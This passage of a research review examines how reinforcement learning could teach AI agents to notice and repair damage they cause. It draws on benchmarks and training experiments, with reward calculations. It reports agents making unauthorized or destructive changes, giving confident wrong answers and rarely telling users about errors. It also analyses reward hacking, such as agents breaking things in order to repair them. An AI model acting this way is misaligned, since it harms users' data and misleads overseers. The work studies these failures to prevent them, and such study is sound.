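The wording of the request also affects $p$. On 76 paired scenarios, Claude Code running GLM-4.6 triggered no traps when the prompt stated what the agent was allowed to do, but triggered them in 17.1% of runs when the researchers removed that passage. The difference shrank to 2.6 percentage points on the larger benchmark, where the scenarios also varied in other ways. If training prompts state permissions more fully than real users do, agents will encounter damage they caused less often in training than in use.

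*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABench, a set of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task comes with conditions for success and a list of the changes the user has authorized. A program replays the agent's tool calls and tests them against both. If the user asks to cancel one meeting in a series and the agent cancels the whole series, it has met the goal but made an unauthorized change.

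Eleven models attempted each task once. They made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that met the goal. The second figure includes 45 tasks where the request is ambiguous, for example because two emails fit the description, and the agent is supposed to ask before doing anything. These tasks have no goal condition, so every attempt counts as meeting the goal. On the other 156 tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorized change, which is a better estimate of how often a grader would reward a side effect. A post-action check would do little for the ambiguous tasks, because the agent can't learn from the outbox which email the user meant.

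DeepSeek V3.2 met the goal in 87.6% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 88.1%, but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorized changes in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in only 7.5%. A reward based on the goal alone would treat the two models almost equally. It could even favor less careful behavior. When the researchers told three models to ask for confirmation, unauthorized changes fell by 52% to 71%, but success also fell by 13 to 17 percentage points, and the reward would reflect only the fall in success.

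*VERIHARM-BENCH* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest rates of what it calls "harmful success", where a run completes a harmless task but does unintended harm along the way. Each of its 150 shell-scripting tasks has one hidden test for the task and another for a particular harm. Four recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI passed the task test in 95.1% of runs. They passed it but also did the harm in 58.2% of all runs, and passed it without doing the harm in 37.0%.

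These rates don't represent everyday use, because the researchers deliberately searched for tasks that led to harm. They had a language model make small changes to the instructions for ordinary tasks until an agent completed the task and did damage. Of the 1,046 candidates this produced, they kept the 150 that other models rated highest. Human reviewers judged 84% of a sample of 25 to be valid. The final evaluation used different, stronger models than the search did, so the problem is not confined to the agents used to find it.

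Chen and colleagues took the task tests unchanged from an existing benchmark, so the tests are a fair sample of ordinary graders. In one task, the agent had to append one file to another, and the altered instructions added that running the script again should not append the same text twice. The agent met this requirement by emptying the source file. The original test checked only the merged file, so it passed. In a training run, the agent would have received the full reward.

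That example also shows the limits of checking, because the agent emptied the file on purpose and would have seen what it expected if it had looked at the folder afterwards. The benchmarks are good evidence that $g$ is often zero, but they don't measure $d$, the chance that a check would have led the agent to recognize the damage.

None of the three studies examined the graders that developers use in training, but experiments with outcome-only training point to the same conclusion. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) reports that agents trained this way on simulated administration and customer-service tasks learned to solve them but broke procedural rules, such as the requirement to read before making a change, in nearly every episode.

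### When every rollout earns the same reward

Group-relative training has a further difficulty, even with a perfect grader. If all rollouts of a task succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero, so the outcome reward provides no learning signal.

The rollouts in a group often all succeed or all fail when a task is very easy or very hard for the model. If each rollout independently succeeds with probability 0.95, all eight rollouts in a group of eight succeed 66% of the time. With a success probability of 0.05, all eight fail equally often. DAPO, a training method related to GRPO, discards such groups.

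Li and Shi use the variance of the rewards within a group to work out when an additional reward can help. This variance is the average of the squared advantages (before any rescaling), so it is zero exactly when all the advantages are. Let $O$ be the outcome reward, $\Phi$ a score for the agent's behavior along the way and $\beta$ the weight given to that score. The total reward is $O + \beta\Phi$, and its variance within the group is

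$$\mathrm{Var}(O + \beta\Phi) = \mathrm{Var}(O) + \beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\Phi) + 2\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(O,\Phi).$$

In the four rollouts of the renaming task, A runs no clean-up; B deletes the notes and finishes; C also deletes them, but notices and tells the user; and D overlooks an import and fails. Let $\Phi$ be 1 for C, which caught the damage, and 0 for the others, with $\beta = 0.4$ as before. The table gives the three terms for this group and for some variations on it.

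| Group | $\mathrm{Var}(O)$ | $\beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\Phi)$ | $2\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(O,\Phi)$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C succeed, D fails | 0.1875 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.2675 |
| All succeed, C catches the damage | 0 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.03 |
| All fail, C catches the damage | 0 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.03 |
| All succeed, no rollout catches the damage | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The outcome reward uses only the first column. Its values vary widely in the original group, but only because D overlooked an import, so the model learns to handle imports. Once it has mastered them and all four rollouts succeed, the outcome reward provides no further training signal, although B and C still delete the notes. The score for catching damage still separates C from the rest, and would do so even if all four rollouts failed. It can't help in the last row either, because no rollout there contains the behavior it is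 meant to reinforce.

An outcome reward can teach checking by itself when the covariance is positive, meaning that rollouts that catch damage succeed more often than the others. In the original group the covariance is 0.0625, but only because the one failed rollout, D, happened not to catch anything. If D had caught the damage instead of C, the covariance would be −0.1875 and the algorithm would make the check less likely. When the grader ignores the damage and checks neither help nor hurt in other ways, these chance covariances average out to zero over many groups.

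GRPO usually divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, so small reward differences matter more than these variances suggest. When all four rollouts succeed and only C gets a bonus, C's advantage after division is about 1.7 whether the bonus is 0.4 or 0.004. If C instead loses 0.004 for the extra tool call and the rewards are otherwise equal, training discourages the check as strongly as the bonus would have encouraged it.

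Even a grader that tests for the damage gives a weak signal if the damage is rare. If 5% of rollouts contain damage, only about 6% of groups of eight will include at least two damaged rollouts, the minimum for comparing one where the agent checked with one where it didn't. In the earlier example, a check was worth 0.015. If a task has a success rate of 80%, distinguishing a difference that small from chance at two standard errors takes nearly 6,000 rollouts with the check and as many without it. Training can work with less certainty than that, but with far fewer rollouts it will often discourage checking.

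### Where outcome rewards can teach checks

Outcome rewards should work much better for teaching agents to rerun tests. If the hidden tests cover what the agent broke, an agent that reruns the project's own tests can find the fault, fix it and turn a failure into a success.

On Terminal-Bench, Luo and colleagues measured an average share of wrong first solutions of $p = 0.68$, an error detection rate of $d = 0.61$ and a repair success rate of $g = 0.49$. At these rates, a final check is worth about 0.20, more than ten times as much as the check in the earlier example. This may help explain why agents almost always check a finished solution but seldom check for damage outside the task. Other explanations are possible, since developers also train models on demonstrations, and OpenAI deliberately trained GPT-5-Codex to run tests until they pass.

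The file-reading experiment by Ding and colleagues offers partial support. Qwen3-8B had to answer a question about a data file without knowing its format, such as which character separated the columns. The model could test one feature of the format at a time, run code based on its best guess, or answer. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, discounted for each test and each code run. The researchers trained the model on this reward with GRPO.

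Training reduced the average number of tests per task from 2.67 to 2.13, while accuracy rose from 95.8% to 99.7%. Both before and after training, the model always ran at least one test before its first attempt at the code. So a reward that depends on success can preserve a checking habit even when each check carries a penalty. It didn't create the habit here, because the model already tested before training. These tests also come before the agent commits to an answer, so they are not post-action checks.

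Reward alone taught the model to keep testing, but not to judge when testing was worthwhile. It tested first regardless of whether the penalty for running code was high or low compared with the penalty for testing. Another version, trained with estimates of how likely each format was, adapted to the penalties, used slightly fewer tests and earned a slightly higher reward (0.268 against 0.259).

A developer could try to extend the effect to other kinds of damage by adding a harm test, like those in VeriHarm-Bench, to the success condition. In the renaming task, a rollout would then earn 1 only if the module works and the notes still exist. A would earn 1, for an advantage of +0.75, and B, C and D would earn 0, for an advantage of −0.25 each. Training would now discourage the clean-up command, which is better for the user than catching the loss afterwards. But C, which discovered and reported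 the loss, would earn no more than B, which didn't notice it, unless C could restore the notes. This kind of outcome reward can teach an agent to avoid damage and to repair what it can, but it gives no credit for telling the user about a loss that the agent can't undo.

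## Building environments in which the agent's actions do damage

An agent learns little about checking if harm almost never occurs in its rollouts, even when the grader tests for it. Developers can make harm more frequent with injected hazards, which are features added to a training environment so that an ordinary action fails or does damage. Most published training environments of this kind make tool calls fail. Commands that succeed but do damage are rare in them, although an agent most needs to check its environment after such commands.

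### How often damage has to happen

If each rollout independently has probability $h$ of containing self-caused damage, a group of eight includes at least one such rollout with probability $1-(1-h)^8$. This is 34% at $h = 0.05$ and 98% at $h = 0.4$.

A single damaged rollout isn't enough, since GRPO has to compare one in which the agent caught the damage with one in which it missed it. If the agent catches a share $q$ of the damage it does, the probability of getting both in a group of eight is

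$$1-(1-hq)^8-\bigl(1-h(1-q)\bigr)^8+(1-h)^8.$$

| Share of groups of eight with | Damage in 5% of rollouts | Damage in 40% of rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| At least one damaged rollout | 34% | 98% |
| At least two damaged rollouts | 6% | 89% |
| One caught and one missed, if the agent catches half the damage | 3% | 68% |
| One caught and one missed, if the agent catches a tenth | 1% | 27% |

Real rollouts of the same task aren't independent, because they all face the same traps. Suppose the 5% of rollouts with damage all come from a tenth of the tasks, and the agent does damage in half its rollouts of those tasks. Nearly 10% of groups would then contain two or more rollouts with damage, compared with 6% under independence. A developer can therefore get part of the benefit just by finding the tasks where a model tends to do damage and training on them more often. One way to find them is the search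 that produced VeriHarm-Bench, in which a language model altered instructions until an agent did harm.

### Setting up the hazard

To build an environment like the renaming task, the developer first takes a snapshot of everything the agent could change. For a coding task, this means every file in the container, including untracked and ignored files. For an office task, it also includes database rows and sent messages. The developer starts every rollout from this snapshot and later compares the environment against it to find what the agent changed.

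Next, the developer creates the hazard by adding `notes.md` to the folder without committing it and making the test suite leave temporary files beside it. The developer does not need to tamper with any command, because the real `git clean` silently deletes `notes.md` along with the temporary files.

Before using the task, the developer has to confirm that an agent can complete it and can repair the damage. One script can carry out the renaming without touching the notes. Another can delete the notes and then restore them using only the tools the agent will have, which works only if a copy exists, such as an editor's backup file. The developer should also run the obvious checks before and after the deletion to confirm that at least one gives a different result.

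In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) examined whether 129 errors that agents had made in simulated environments could be fixed. They labelled a fix "demonstrated" if they had corrected the error by executing a sequence of permitted actions (57 errors), "proven impossible" if the environment's code showed that no available operation could correct it (15), and "unknown" otherwise (57). Even in simulations whose code anyone can read, it is often hard to establish whether an error can be repaired. An irreparable error may still be useful in training because the agent can report it, but the grader has to know whether to expect a repair or a report.

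The agent then works in a fresh copy of the environment, preferably with real software. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford built a test environment of this type, RetryRealistic, for *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026). It has real files with real permissions, SQLite databases, shell commands that run as actual processes, and a small local web server. Each of its 30 tasks has a known answer and an alternative route to it. Software between the agent and its tools injects nine types of fault. Some clear up on a retry half the time, and others persist. Three of the nine can come from the operating system or the web server itself, such as a permission error on a file that the agent really can't open.

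In 118 of the 2,100 runs with a planned fault in the RetryRealistic evaluation, the agent never made the call that would have triggered it. In 84 of the 307 runs where a fault that truncates or degrades data did trigger, the output contained nothing the fault could alter. A developer who counts the planned hazards in a training environment will therefore overestimate how many the agent met. RetryRealistic's shell allows only 24 commands for reading and transforming data, so a hazard like the lost notes would need a more permissive shell.

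### Comparing the final state with the permitted changes

After the rollout, a program compares the final state with the snapshot. Let $\Delta$ be the set of all differences, $R$ the changes the task requires and $P$ the changes it permits, which include $R$. The agent has completed the task if $\Delta$ contains everything in $R$, and it has done damage if $\Delta$ contains anything outside $P$. For the renaming task, $R$ consists of the new module name and the corrected imports, and $P$ also includes the caches that a test run leaves behind. The deletion of `notes.md` is in $\Delta$ but not in $P$, so it counts as damage.

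This grader doesn't require the developer to foresee every way of doing harm, because any change that isn't permitted counts as damage. But it also produces false alarms. Dokme and colleagues compared states in this way to find candidates for their benchmark, and the program flagged 1,886 changes in 1,185 of 4,568 task attempts. A flag didn't prove an error, since an agent may have found a valid alternative to the reference solution, so they reviewed doubtful cases individually. Training produces too many rollouts for that, so if $P$ is too narrow, the agent will lose reward for harmless differences in how it works.

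The final state also may not show everything the agent did. If an agent emails a customer twice, the customer's record may still look correct. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses one grader to check the final state and another to check the history of effects by counting how often each change reached the outside service. Its main hazard is a lost acknowledgement, where a request such as a payment succeeds but the agent receives a connection error and may repeat the request.

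Sah and colleagues also ran every trial twice with the same random seed, once with the fault and once without. Let $C_i$ be 1 if the fault-free run of trial $i$ succeeded and $F_i$ be 1 if the faulty run did. The recovery rate among tasks the agent could otherwise do is

$$\frac{\sum_i C_i F_i}{\sum_i C_i}.$$

Agents built on two small Llama models succeeded in 83.5% of the fault-free runs, and their conditional recovery rate was 46.7%. With paired runs, a developer can tell an agent that can't do the task from one that can't recover from a fault.

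In the "naive retry" condition, a fixed rule repeated any failed call up to three times, and 53.3% of trials ended with a duplicate effect. Because the rule made the retries, this figure is weak evidence about the models' judgement, but it shows how reliably retrying without a check does damage. In the five workflows where nothing in the service blocked duplicates, all 400 trials produced one.

A comparison of the first and last states also can't distinguish an agent that never deleted the notes from one that deleted and restored them. To reward the two differently, a developer also needs a snapshot after each action that changes the environment.

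### Four kinds of hazard

| Hazard | Example in the renaming project | When the agent causes damage |
|---|---|---|
| Failed call | `git mv` stops with a permission error | If it responds badly, for instance by deleting the file it couldn't move |
| False or stale result | A search for imports returns only half the matches | If it relies on the result, for instance by deleting code that is still in use |
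| Command that reaches further than expected | `git clean` removes the notes along with the temporary files | Immediately |
| Change by a user meanwhile | The user edits `helpers.py` while the agent is working | If it overwrites or reverts the edit |

Failed tool calls are the most common hazard in published training work. *Agent-Reflex* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) and *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) injected only error messages. *BENCH2ROBUST* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) combined six kinds of failed call with three kinds of false result. A failed call that leaves the environment unchanged does no damage, so an agent trained on such calls mainly learns when to retry, switch tools or give up.

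False results are harder for agents to handle. When RetryRealistic returned truncated or degraded data, four agents gave a confident wrong answer in 38.3% of runs. One agent read half the rows of a sales table and reported their sum as the total revenue. When the system denied permission, agents gave a confident wrong answer in only 15.3% of runs, and in 78.1% they reported that they couldn't get the data or gave no answer. In 91% of the runs where a fault returned partial or malformed data, agents repeated the affected call at most once. A wrong answer doesn't itself damage the environment, but the same mistake can if the agent's next step is a write. UndoBench's lost acknowledgement is also a false result, since the error message implies a failure that didn't happen, and an agent that retries causes damage itself.

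Commands that affect more than they should are the clearest source of self-caused damage, but they appear mainly in benchmarks. VeriHarm-Bench and the scenarios for overeager coding agents contain many such commands and already include graders. A developer could probably turn these benchmarks into training tasks by adding ways to repair the damage. Agent-Reflex, Bench2Robust and the experiment by Wu and colleagues include no such commands.

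In the best-documented case from a major developer, OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who made conflicting edits that the model had to leave alone. OpenAI added this user because its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits during a rollout. An earlier Codex system card, published in December (OpenAI, 2025), already had a section on avoiding data-destructive actions. For GPT-5.3-Codex, the company also built a test of whether the model preserves a user's changes, and it added instructions to the command-line tool so that the model would clarify conflicting edits before going on. Any improvement users see may come partly from those instructions.

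### What training on failed calls achieves

Agent-Reflex is the largest of these projects. Dong and colleagues started from 557 widely used tool-server specifications in Smithery, a public registry. The servers in it follow the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. For each specification, one language-model agent assembled a database and another wrote tools to work on it. The researchers kept a tool only if it compiled, passed its tests, obeyed the rules for changing the database and let a program verify the outcome. They produced 60 tasks per environment, more than 33,000 in total.

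The injected failures are based on real ones from agents run on nine public benchmarks. Of the 177,700 tool returns logged, 24,510 (about 14%) were errors, which were sorted into eight families.

| Failure family | Share of errors | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|
| Server or gateway unavailable | 33.6% | Retry after a pause, then switch server |
| Authentication or permission | 17.9% | Renew credentials or ask for access |
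| Timeout | 14.7% | Check whether the state changed, then retry |
| Resource missing | 10.5% | Verify the name or search for the resource |
| Invalid argument | 10.2% | Correct the call |
| General execution error | 8.3% | Inspect the evidence before choosing a response |
| Rate limit | 4.5% | Slow down or combine requests |
| Network connection | 0.3% | Treat as temporary unless it recurs |

While building the tasks, the software had a 0.2 probability of replacing each tool return with an error. It chose evenly among the error families so that the agent would meet even the rare ones often enough to learn from them. The researchers kept a task with injected errors only if a program could verify a recovery.

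Only the advice on timeouts explicitly includes a post-action check. That check may matter in these environments because the published formula replaces the tool's true return, which suggests that the tool has already run. If it has, an agent that repeats a write after an injected timeout could perform the write twice, as in UndoBench.

Training had three stages. In the first, nine models attempted the tasks, and one of them, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, extracted 1,170 short recovery rules by comparing successful and failed attempts. Some of the rules amount to post-action checks. One rule, from an environment for running research projects, is to re-check the session, source and report records after every transition. Another, for a market-data service, includes the reminder that "accepted requests are not evidence of returned data".

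In the second stage, Qwen3-8B learned from 54,000 of its own successful attempts. For some, the researchers restored the environment to a point just before the model's first mistake and showed it the relevant rule. For others, they restarted the task with the rule or had a simulated user correct the model. They then removed the rules from the examples so that the model would learn to apply them without seeing them. Since the environment went back to its state before the mistake, these examples teach the agent to avoid the mistake but don't require it to repair the effects.

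The third stage was reinforcement learning on 2,500 tasks from another project, EnvScaler. Two of the eight rollouts in each group contained injected failures, and the algorithm compared outcome rewards across all eight. The model also scored each rollout's tokens a second time, with the recovery rules in its prompt, and training gave more weight to tokens that the rules made more likely.

The trained model averaged 58.6 on five tool-use benchmarks, up from 40.2 for the original Qwen3-8B and ahead of EnvScaler's own model at 50.9. On AgentNoiseBench, which corrupts tool results and user messages, its score rose from 12.3 to 29.1, still well below GPT-5.2 at 55.8. These gains come from the whole training recipe, and the results don't show how much the injected failures contributed. The published ablations remove types of training example and the token-level signal but keep the injected failures,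 and changing the share of faulty rollouts in the final stage made little difference.

Among the types of tool noise, the model's lead over both the original and EnvScaler's model was clearest for misleading and incomplete results. This is encouraging for silent errors, because these results contain no error message and training had injected only errors. The rules about trusting records may have helped. But the test corrupts what the agent reads, and the scores don't show whether the agent checks what it has written.

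Bench2Robust injects failures at a higher rate. Each tool call has a 40% chance of an injected failure, up to five per episode and two in a row on the same tool. Timeouts, rate limits, server errors, authentication errors, malformed responses and changed interfaces stop the call from running. Partial data, stale values and factual errors change only the response, and the call itself runs normally.

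Chen and colleagues also control what kind of recovery is possible, because random failures make it hard to tell a good decision from a lucky one. In some episodes the original route still works, and the agent should retry it. In others the agent has to switch to an equivalent tool. In the rest every route is blocked, and the agent should stop and hand the task over.

In their main experiment, Qwen3-4B completed 64.3% of 402 unseen retail tasks without faults and 20.1% with them. Reinforcement learning raised the completion rate with faults to 26.4% and left the rate without faults almost unchanged at 64.5%. Adding notes to the prompt about alternative tools and past recovery rates helped more, raising the untrained model's completion rate with faults to 36.9%. Training and notes together raised it to 40.8%. The researchers also used the notes during training, because without them the model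 produced too few successful recoveries to learn from.

A timeout in Bench2Robust always means that nothing happened, so repeating the call is safe. An agent trained only there could learn to retry after any timeout, which is unsafe for a payment that may already have gone through. UndoBench tests faults that occur before a change, partway through it, and after it but before the acknowledgement. Blind retries caused no duplicates when the fault came before the change, but verification made recovery substantially safer when the fault came after it. An environment meant to teach checking should therefore include timeouts both before and after the change, with the same error message, so that the agent can tell them apart only by inspecting the environment.

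Wu and colleagues examined how injected failures affect training. They trained a 3B model on TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which agents search for transport, meals and accommodation and then write an itinerary. During training, each tool call failed at random with a fixed probability. The model learned about as well as usual at failure rates up to 5%. At 10%, it learned more slowly and less steadily, and completed noticeably fewer test tasks.

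A failure rate of 10% per call would affect most rollouts. Successful attempts in the preparatory training data averaged about nine tool calls, and at that length 61% of rollouts would contain at least one failure, compared with 37% at a rate of 5%. The error message also described the tool as unavailable, although a second call would have worked nine times out of ten. The test environment had no failures, so the experiment could measure any harm from injecting them but couldn't detect a gain in robustness.

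Chen and colleagues used a much higher failure rate without reducing performance on fault-free tasks. They mixed normal and faulty rollouts, introduced harder scenarios gradually and capped the failures in each episode, any of which may explain the difference. Nobody has compared the two set-ups directly, but the two results suggest that how developers introduce failures matters at least as much as how many they introduce.

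### Errors that return success

The main objection to this approach, from Dokme and colleagues, is that injected faults show up as an error or a missing acknowledgement, whereas an agent's own mistakes usually don't. If a customer-service agent switches on roaming for the wrong phone line, the tool returns a success message. An agent trained on failed calls may become very good at responding to error messages and still never look for damage when there is no error message.

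The objection applies to most of the training environments described above, though less to the three false results in Bench2Robust. It doesn't apply to a hazard like the lost notes, where the environment is staged but the command and its lack of output are real. However, a developer still has to think of each such hazard, and may miss the mistakes that agents actually make.

SecondChance starts from those mistakes. Ten open-weight models attempted 487 tasks in three simulated environments, and the researchers selected 129 of their errors. They restored the state and conversation to the point immediately after each error and had other models continue from there. The models continued under four conditions: no help, a notice that an earlier action was wrong, the location of that action, and a repair plan. For a complete recovery, the model had to correct the error, leave protected data intact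 and finish the task. In tasks with a simulated user, the model also had to tell the user about the error, follow the applicable policy and make no false claims.

| Help given | Error corrected, all 12 models | Complete recovery, all 12 models | Error corrected, GPT-6.1-sol | Complete recovery, GPT-6.1-sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2% | 21% | 16% |
| Notice of an error | 2% | 2% | 21% | 15% |
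| Location of the error | 2% | 2% | 27% | 16% |
| Repair plan | 11% | 5% | 43% | 27% |

OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol was the best of the 12 models. It and one other model ran in only two of the three environments, so the columns aren't strictly comparable.

These rates include errors that nobody can fix. No model corrected any of the 15 errors proven impossible to fix, and across all conditions the models corrected four of the 57 whose fixability is unknown. Even where a fix was demonstrated, the best model completed 54% of recoveries with a plan in the two environments it ran in, and every model failed to correct 12 of the 57 errors. In the environment with scripted user requests, the error most like the lost notes is an unwanted change elsewhere. Models corrected such changes in one of 156 runs without help and in 57 of 156 with a plan.

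This is evidence against the idea that more checking would be enough. A successful post-action check gives the agent roughly the same information as the "location" condition did, that a particular action went wrong, and for most models knowing this changed almost nothing. They also seldom told the user about the error. In the customer-service environment, GPT-6.1-sol did so in 74% of its runs without a plan, while no other model did so in more than 6%. However, most runs continued another model's conversation, and an agent might respond differently to damage it had just found itself.

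The results also complicate the case for checking promptly. Dokme and colleagues traced 30 attempts state by state to see when repair became impossible. In the nine where they could identify the exact moment, the wrong action itself made repair impossible, so even an immediate check would have come too late. Another 14 errors were still fixable at the end, so a final check would have been soon enough. The sample comes from one simulated environment and provides no evidence about accidents like the Gemini CLI incident, where one undetected failure led to further damage.

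A developer could use the same method for training by starting rollouts from states in which an agent has just made a real mistake. Every rollout would then contain silent damage, but the model would still need to repair some of it for the algorithm to have anything to reinforce. If the correction rates without help applied evenly to all tasks, about 15% of groups of eight rollouts would contain at least one correction at the average rate of 2%, and about 85% would at GPT-6.1-sol's rate of 21%. This approach therefore seems more promising for strong models, while weaker ones would probably need hints or demonstrations first. It would also leave out part of the skill, because a rollout that begins after the deletion can't teach the agent to list the folder beforehand.

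## Rewarding the agent for catching its own damage

In an environment with injected hazards, some rollouts end without damage, some contain damage that the agent repairs, and some contain damage that it never notices. The developer has to decide how much to reward each kind. Some natural choices teach the agent to break things, and others teach it to run checks that can't find anything.

### Four things to reward

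| Reward for | What it teaches | How an agent can exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| An undamaged final state | Avoiding risky commands, and repairing damage where possible | Changing as little as possible, even where the task calls for changes |
| The act of checking | Running commands that count as checks | Running cheap or repeated checks that could not reveal the damage |
| Detecting damage that exists | Looking for damage and recognising it | Causing damage in order to find it; reporting damage in every rollout, if false alarms cost nothing |
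| Repairing damage | Undoing a mistake before finishing | Causing damage that is easy to undo |

An agent can learn to exploit a reward without planning to. If a few rollouts happen to do what the right-hand column describes and earn more reward than the rest of their group, GRPO makes that behaviour more likely.

Rewarding an undamaged final state comes closest to what users want, and it also teaches some checking if actions do damage often enough. In the earlier example, a check was worth 0.015 when 5% of actions did damage, and it would be worth 0.12 if 40% did. But under this reward the agent earns nothing for discovering a loss it can't undo, so a developer may want to reward detection too.

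### Breaking things in order to repair them

Suppose a developer gives a reward of 1.0 for a task finished without damage, 0.8 for a finished task with damage that the agent repaired, and 0 if the agent missed the damage. The developer then finds that the agent still checks too rarely, and adds a bonus of 0.3 for catching damage. A repaired run now earns 1.1, more than the 1.0 for a run without damage.

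A hypothetical agent does damage in 10% of rollouts during ordinary work, and it catches and repairs half of that damage. A second agent works the same way but also deletes a file it has just copied, and then puts it back.

| Average reward | Works normally | Also breaks and repairs something |
|---|---|---|
| Without the bonus | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| With the bonus | 0.955 | 1.045 |

The change might look like carelessness. An agent trained with the bonus could learn to prefer `git clean` over deleting the temporary files by name, because `git clean` also deletes the notes, which the agent can then restore from an editor's backup for a reward of 1.1.

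A bonus below 0.2 is safe, but it only raises the reward for a repaired run from 0.8 to another number below 1. Irreparable damage needs its own value, perhaps 0.5 if the agent reports it. That value has to be lower than the reward for a repair, or the agent gains by reporting damage it could have fixed. A false report in a clean run should also lower the reward.

The safe ordering has a drawback in group-relative training. Since every token of a rollout gets the same advantage, the check and the repair share the fate of the command that did the damage. These are the advantages in four groups of four rollouts, without the bonus:

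| Group | Clean run | Repaired run | Missed damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 repaired, 3 missed | – | +0.60 | −0.20 |
| 1 clean, 1 repaired, 2 missed | +0.55 | +0.35 | −0.45 |
| 2 clean, 1 repaired, 1 missed | +0.30 | +0.10 | −0.70 |
| 3 clean, 1 repaired | +0.05 | −0.15 | – |

In the last group, training makes the check and the repair less likely along with the deletion. A repaired run has a positive advantage only if the group's average reward is below 0.8. This is another reason to use hazards that most rollouts trigger, or to start rollouts from an already damaged state. In that state, no rollout can be clean, and the agent gains nothing by breaking things first. The alternative is to reward individual actions.

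### Zero reward for any damage

A developer can remove any incentive to break things and then repair them by giving no reward for repaired damage. *Learning What to Change* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) did this for a tutoring agent that keeps a student's files, learning record and reminders. One real command in the environment changes more than expected, because logging a learning event also automatically updates the student's profile. In one case, Qwen3.8-27B wrote an accurate handout on conditional probability and then logged an event, which changed the profile even though the student had submitted no work.

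The training software takes a snapshot of the workspace after every tool call. The reward for a rollout is

$$R = (1-C)\,(0.35\,T + 0.35\,P + 0.30\,J).$$

$T$ is the share of required changes that the agent made, $P$ the share of workflow rules it followed, and $J$ a language model's score for the teaching. $C$ is 1 if any snapshot contains a critical violation, such as an unrequested learning event or a change to a protected file, and 0 otherwise. Because the snapshots also capture changes that the agent later overwrites, an agent that does damage and then repairs it perfectly still scores 0.

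Post-action checks affect this reward only through $P$, whose rules include validating saved files. Wang and colleagues weight six kinds of rule equally, so validation would add about 0.06 if all six applied to a task. After a critical violation, a check adds nothing because no later action can raise the reward above 0.

Training cut the number of runs with a forbidden side effect from 84 of 180 to 18, and raised the weighted share of runs that passed every test from 51% to 81%. But the agent seems to have learned mainly to avoid making changes. It passed all 30 runs of tasks that call for an explanation and no change to the profile, up from 13. On diagnostic tasks, which require reading the student's history and then making selected changes, it passed 12 of 30 runs both before and after training. In two small categories that require a change, profile updates and scheduling, its passes fell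 from 6 of 6 to 4 of 6.

The number of failures in the tests of saved files didn't fall either (4 of 84 before, 6 of 84 after), but there was little room for improvement. The experiment didn't vary the parts of the reward, so it can't show whether the rule about validation had any effect. It does show that reinforcement learning can make an agent avoid side effects without teaching it to look for them.

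### Rewards and penalties for single actions

Li and Shi attach part of the reward to individual actions. A rule engine, an ordinary program with no language model, examines each action and the state just before it. If the action breaks a rule, its tokens receive a penalty of $-\lambda$. If the action does something a rule requires, its tokens receive a credit of $+\beta$. The ordinary outcome reward still applies to the whole rollout. The algorithm normalises the two kinds of reward separately before combining them, so the outcome reward can't overwhelm the sparser penalties and credits.

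The first test used the simulated administration and customer-service tasks where agents trained only on outcomes broke rules in nearly every episode. Agents trained with the penalties and credits followed the rules in nearly every episode and still completed most of their tasks. This held for models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

The second test used Terminal-Bench and penalised destructive shell commands, such as recursively deleting files or dropping a database. Li and Shi trained Qwen3-4B five times with each reward.

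| Average over five training runs | Outcome reward and penalty | Outcome reward only |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per episode | 0.66 | 3.71 |
| Tasks completed | 9.7% | 12.2% |
| Productive actions per episode | About 13 | About 4 |

Violations per productive action fell even more steeply, from about 0.9 to 0.05, so the agent didn't become safer by doing less. The difference in completed tasks is within the variation between training runs, but both completion figures are so low that the experiment provides little evidence about how a penalty would affect a capable agent. An agent that can finish these tasks sometimes has good reason to delete a directory, and a penalty might hinder it. The result also concerns avoiding dangerous commands and doesn't depend on the agent inspecting the environment afterwards.

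### Four rules for a penalty

From these and other experiments, Li and Shi draw four design rules:

1. Penalise an action that a program can recognise, and never a lack of progress. If unproductive steps carry a penalty, the cheapest way to avoid it is to take no steps.
2. Keep the outcome reward as the main reason to act.
3. Pair each penalty with a credit for the action that complies with the rule, so that the agent has something to move towards.
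4. Make sure that the agent already performs the compliant action now and then, and that it can't fake it.

The evidence for the second rule comes from theorem proving. Li and Shi trained a 30-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a program can verify step by step. One version received a penalty for each proof step that produced an error, and no credit. Its success rate fell to about zero in all three training runs, because the model could avoid errors by attempting nothing. A version with both a penalty and a credit failed in two runs and reached full success in the third, so a credit makes collapse less certain but doesn't prevent it. Three versions without a penalty kept working in every run.

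An agent penalised for unnoticed damage could avoid the penalty the same way, by never changing anything. The outcome reward has to outweigh this incentive to do nothing, and it can do so only if the agent completes some of its tasks.

The fourth rule fails if the agent never performs the desired action. Li and Shi built a task in which the agent can write to a protected file only after reading an access file and requesting permission. Otherwise, the write returns a success message but does nothing. The agent didn't read the access file in any rollout, so it never received credit for doing so, and every method that relied on reward alone scored zero until the researchers added a demonstration.

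The need to stop the agent from faking compliance is also a reason not to use a language model to judge whether it checked properly. In another experiment, a 1.7-billion-parameter agent learned either from the rule engine or from its own judgement of whether it had broken the rules. Violations averaged 0.38 per episode with the rule engine and 0.94 with self-judgement. The self-judgement caught every real violation but wrongly flagged about 6% of compliant actions. Task success averaged 0.33 with the rule engine and 0 with self-judgement. That advantage is uncertain, because the rule engine's results had a standard deviation of 0.47 over three runs, which is what one complete success and two complete failures would give.

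### A missing check is an omission

The first rule makes post-action checks awkward to teach. If the agent deletes some files and carries on, its fault is failing to check the result, so there is no action to penalise.

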